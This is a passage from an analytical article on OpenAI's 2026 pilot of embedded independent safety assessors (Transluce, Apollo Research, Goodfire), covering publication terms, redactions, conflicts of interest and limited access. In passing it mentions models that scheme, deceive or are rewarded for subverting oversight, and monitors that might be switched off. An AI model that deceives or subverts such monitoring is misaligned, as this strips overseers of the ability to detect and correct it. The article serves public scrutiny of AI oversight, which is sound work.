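The 2026 terms give assessors more freedom to publish than OpenAI's earlier contracts did. The excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, and treated the outputs of unreleased models and even the contract's terms as confidential. As recently as June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that its report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. Lawyers have reason to check a report for trade secrets, but a communications team is responsible for the company's image.

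Transluce now has editorial control of its report. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for redactions, but Transluce may tell readers if these meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers an essential part of the pilot. These rights are useful because a redaction can remove the evidence for a conclusion but leave the conclusion in the report, and readers then need to know how much they are taking on trust.

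Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If the records were outside its permitted access and OpenAI refused to confirm the gap, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited the conclusions, but it couldn't report the gap.

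The most serious restriction on Transluce is that its public report can cover only released models, even though its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If the internal model turned out to be much more deceptive than the released ones, the report could be accurate and still leave readers with too favourable an impression. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company should see them.

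*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing a weakness too early can help attackers. Delay makes less sense for a finding that a company's tests are unreliable, since the public may be relying on those tests in the meantime.

### Donors, shareholders and AEF-1

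Independent evaluators need funding, and much of the money in AI safety comes from people who work in AI. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted personal donations, and neither company gave Transluce any money directly.

This could make Transluce more critical of OpenAI, even unintentionally. Losing the Anthropic donors would cost it about a third of its revenue, and if their holdings are mostly Anthropic shares, their ability to give depends on how well Anthropic does. But Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment with deeper access, and because the details aren't final, it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. There is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out. Readers can check how well Transluce supports each criticism and whether it has understated any problems.

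The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for such work is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under Requirement 2.3, evaluators must publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy for their independent evaluations. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so meeting the standard is not an outside endorsement of Transluce, but readers can check its practices against specific requirements.

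Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with requirement 2.3. Transluce bars funders from editorial control, refuses money that would put any area of research off limits, and owns no shares in AI developers. It may accept payment for evaluations but must disclose it, and had carried out no paid evaluations by early November 2026. Staff and board members with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse or dependant, may not evaluate that developer's models.

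The policy's automatic ban applies only to the developer under evaluation, so someone with a large stake in Anthropic could still assess OpenAI. That person would have to report the potential conflict, and Transluce could then recuse them or check their work more closely. The revenue figures count only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so the 32% would not include a donor who had left Anthropic a month earlier and kept millions of dollars in shares.

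Apollo differs because it has investors and a product to sell. Its status as a public benefit corporation, with one mission-first director, may help when the board decides whether to accept a profitable contract that would compromise the company's research. A policy under AEF-1 should answer questions that this status doesn't settle, such as which employees are fit to assess OpenAI.

Apollo's product, Watcher, creates a more specific conflict. Apollo is assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect misbehaving models, and it sells software that detects misbehaving agents, so evidence that OpenAI's monitoring is inadequate would help advertise Watcher. Apollo's past work with OpenAI may instead bias it in OpenAI's favor, since it helped stress-test OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming and may now have to judge training that uses them. Neither conflict disqualifies Apollo, because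 few groups without such experience could do the work, but Apollo should disclose both in its reports.

Goodfire, also a public benefit corporation, has Anthropic as a shareholder unless Anthropic has sold its stake. An evaluator can take an employee with a conflict of interest off a project, but a shareholder profits from the company's success whoever does the work. Goodfire can keep OpenAI's information from its investors and disclose Anthropic's investment whenever it publishes findings about OpenAI. OpenAI has its own rules for the programme on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually stop people with access to a company's secrets from moving straight to work that would benefit a competitor.

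How much Goodfire's conflict matters depends on how OpenAI uses the results. Companies often hire consultants who have links to their rivals. If Goodfire only helps OpenAI's researchers find faults, the main concern is confidentiality, because OpenAI can check the findings and has good reason to ignore any that are wrong. If OpenAI cites Goodfire's work as independent evidence that its models are safe, outsiders would need the same disclosures expected of an evaluator under AEF-1, including whether OpenAI paid.

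OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but the screening still gives the company some say over who examines it. If Transluce objects to a refusal or a redaction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce calls the committee independent, but the committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce's own funding policy treats the Foundation as part of OpenAI. The process includes no appeal to anyone fully outside the organisation.

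### Less than employee access

Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can see only selected evaluations, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each further request.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

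These limits affect what an assessor can discover as well as how quickly. An assessor who asks for a particular record already suspects that it matters. An employee's remark that "you're looking at the wrong system" or an ordinary argument between engineers on Slack can reveal a problem that the assessor would never have thought to ask about. Employees may decide to say nothing if the company will know that they spoke to the assessor.

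OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. It added that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak was one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, so he may have a grievance, but he also knows better than most what outside investigators need. He also argued more generally that embedded auditors can't do their job if a company hires them for one task. Being hired for one task describes Goodfire's role better than Apollo's, though all four groups have a fixed subject.

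### Reasons to begin with a pilot

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers start embedding evaluators now and improve the arrangements later. It argues for embedding partly on security grounds, because evaluators can study sensitive material on the developer's premises under stronger controls than if the developer sent it out. The two sides still have to settle how long assessments should last, how evaluators gather information, what they may disclose and whom to turn to in a disagreement, among other questions. A short pilot is an easy way to find out which rules don't work.

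The conflicts of interest described above give OpenAI another reason for caution, since it is letting in a company partly owned by its main competitor and a nonprofit that gets much of its money from that competitor's employees. Unlimited access to internal messages from the start would be a lot to ask, even of a company with nothing to hide. Mowshowitz argues, more practically, that people should be glad OpenAI chose credible groups and useful questions when nobody was forcing it to, though he still considers the programme a retreat from Altman's promise.

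GovAI does not think limited pilots are enough. It recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, covering how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned. A six-week visit that leads to one report falls far short of this. A pilot can also replace the full programme, since the developer gets much of the good publicity at the start. Apollo Research's own *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings.

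As a sensible safeguard against this, Transluce will publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Outsiders can then compare the pilot with the longer assessment planned for 2027. If OpenAI grants access it refused in the pilot, the argument for starting small will look much stronger.

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the full scope of Apollo's pilot assessment, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

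If Meinke is right, Apollo can't properly assess most of the claims it agreed to examine. Evidence from one part of one model's training might show that this part rewarded subversion, but it couldn't rule out the same problem in the rest of the training, and it would reveal little about how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them. The dispute may be over an early misunderstanding that the two sides can still resolve. Meinke's complaint is good evidence of Apollo's independence, because he criticised OpenAI publicly while his colleagues still depended on it for access to nearly everything they needed to examine.
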